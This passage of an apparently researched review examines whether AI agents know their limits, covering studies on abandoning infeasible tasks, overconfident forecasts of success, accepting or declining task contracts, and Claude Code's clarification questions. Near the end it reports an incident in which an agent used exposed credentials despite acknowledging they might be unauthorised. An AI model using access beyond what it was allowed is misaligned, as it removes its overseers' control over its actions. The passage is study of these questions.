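| Chosen for abandoning blocked tasks | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Chosen for both abandoning blocked tasks and solving feasible ones | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

The search that rewarded only abandonment didn't improve the agent's results on new blocked tasks, and it halved the number of feasible tasks the agent solved. The search that rewarded both abandoning and solving tasks kept the agent useful, but its two extra successes on blocked tasks could easily be luck, because the agent tried each task once. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement on blocked computer tasks carried over to new ones.

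Choosing an agent's harness only for how well it abandons infeasible tasks can make the agent worse at feasible ones, even if it rarely gives up on them. On new feasible computer tasks, the harness chosen only for abandonment solved 56%, while the one chosen for both abandoning infeasible tasks and solving feasible ones solved 64%. The first wrongly gave up on 4% of the tasks and the second on 1%, so more than half of the difference in tasks solved came from tasks that the agent attempted and failed. A search that doesn't test harnesses on feasible tasks can't detect when a change makes the agent worse at them.

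The hardest obstacles were those that appeared only after work had begun, such as when an order turned out to belong to someone else. None of the three harnesses correctly handled any of the 11 new customer-service tasks of this kind, even under a looser standard that ignored the reason given.

In another test, Chen and colleagues asked the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. In the customer-service tasks, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. A merely suggestible agent would have given up right and wrong judgements about equally often. This looks like a limited form of the responsiveness to evidence that self-government seems to require. However, the agent could gather more evidence before answering, and a single neutral request doesn't test whether it would keep its right judgements under pressure.

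### Forecasting success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know the limits of their competence. They had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first one's chance of success before it began, while it worked and after it finished. In another condition, the researchers told the second agent to look for faults in the finished work before giving its estimate.

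| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | Average forecast after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All these forecasts were far too high, and they did little to separate the successes from the failures. Given a random pair of one solved task and one failed task, random guessing would give the solved task the higher estimate half the time. After seeing the finished work, the three models did so 51–58% of the time. They did slightly better before the work began, at 53–64%, despite having less information, but with so few tasks this difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may distract the forecaster from how hard the task is.

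Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts of its own success show that an agent can become better calibrated during a task without getting better at telling which tasks it will solve. The forecasts averaged 58% when a quarter of the work was done, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, so the average must have matched its true success rate of 27% at some point between the last two. But its confidence fell about as much on tasks it would solve as on those it would fail. A user who stopped the agent whenever it became doubtful would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

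Looking for faults brought every model's forecasts closer to the truth. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for successes and failures by the same amount. Anyone who knew the model's record could have corrected its ordinary forecasts at least as well without the search. A developer can fix an agent's calibration this way, but she can't use such a correction to identify which tasks the agent will fail.

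The forecaster in these experiments was a separate run of the model, so it was judging something closer to a copy of itself than to itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models directly, before they tried a programming task, whether they would solve it. All were overconfident, though most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would not somewhat better than chance.

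Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on their estimates. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if it solved the task and lost it $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. Accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50%, so a model that gives itself a 70% chance at nearly every task will accept nearly every contract.

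The models' decisions largely made sense given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, though no better at telling the tasks apart. Even a rough ranking of tasks helps an agent that declines the ones near the bottom. After similar experience, GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing.

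Barkan and colleagues' models acted on their estimates, but the estimates were bad. Chen and colleagues' agent often recognised an obstacle correctly but then failed to respond properly. This difference may be due to the situations as much as the models. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate and then a decision before any work began, whereas the agent in the blocked tasks had to change its plan in response to what it noticed, sometimes after it had started. An agent that is good at declining contracts could easily be bad at dropping one it has already begun.

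Several newer studies cast doubt on the value of asking an agent how sure it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of tasks. When agents reported their uncertainty in more detail, their average success rate was also slightly lower, at 27.0% compared with 28.6%.

An agent's estimates can be uninformative without being overconfident. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed data analyses and estimated how often each would give a more positive answer if it were repeated with slightly different but reasonable choices. Its estimates were only moderately correlated with the actual results when the data contained a real effect (0.34), and hardly correlated when there was none (0.18). The case with no effect involves a limit of the task, since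 no analyst can find an effect that isn't in the data. Most of the estimates fell between 30 and 70 out of 100, as if the agent were hedging.

An accurate forecast might also come from a model's knowledge of AI systems in general rather than of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what language models say about their own behaviour with how they behave. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the study's measure). A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself. The most advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

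This matters less for competence than for other traits. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in capability was specific to a model. An agent that knows what AI systems generally find difficult may therefore know most of what it needs to decide whether to ask for help, though that knowledge won't warn it about a weakness that only it has.

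### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people's use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for their own work rather than for test tasks with planted obstacles. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

Users interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users also became more willing to let the agent act without approving each step, doing so in about 20% of sessions at first and in over 40% by their 750th session. They seem to have switched from checking everything in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

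The longest turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The growth was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that an agent's independence doesn't simply follow from its capability. Anthropic thinks independence depends on how users and products behave as well as on the developer's choice.

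Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used Claude to classify the sessions. It trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and thinks the increase in questions on complex tasks suggests that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. But it acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect when it stops. Complex tasks also offer more choices to ask about, so an agent that asked at random points would ask more questions on them too. To find out whether the questions reflect self-knowledge, researchers would need to know how well the agent would have done without asking. Experimenters made a similar comparison when they tested monkeys' memory, comparing performance on tests the monkeys chose to take with performance on tests they had to take.

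In 35% of the cases where Claude Code stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% it asked for test results or other diagnostic information. In 13%, it asked the user to clarify a vague request, which is a response to a task limit. In another 23%, it asked for credentials, access or approval, which mostly concern authority limits. Anthropic's incomplete list of common reasons doesn't include Claude Code doubting its ability to do the work. An agent might offer a choice of approaches because it doubts one of them, but most of these questions seem to be about what the user wants or permits.

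Stopping at an authority limit is also weak evidence that an agent respects it, because an agent without a password has to ask for one, whatever it thinks about permission. The test is harder when the agent finds a password that nobody meant it to use. In OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident, according to Chen and colleagues, an agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.
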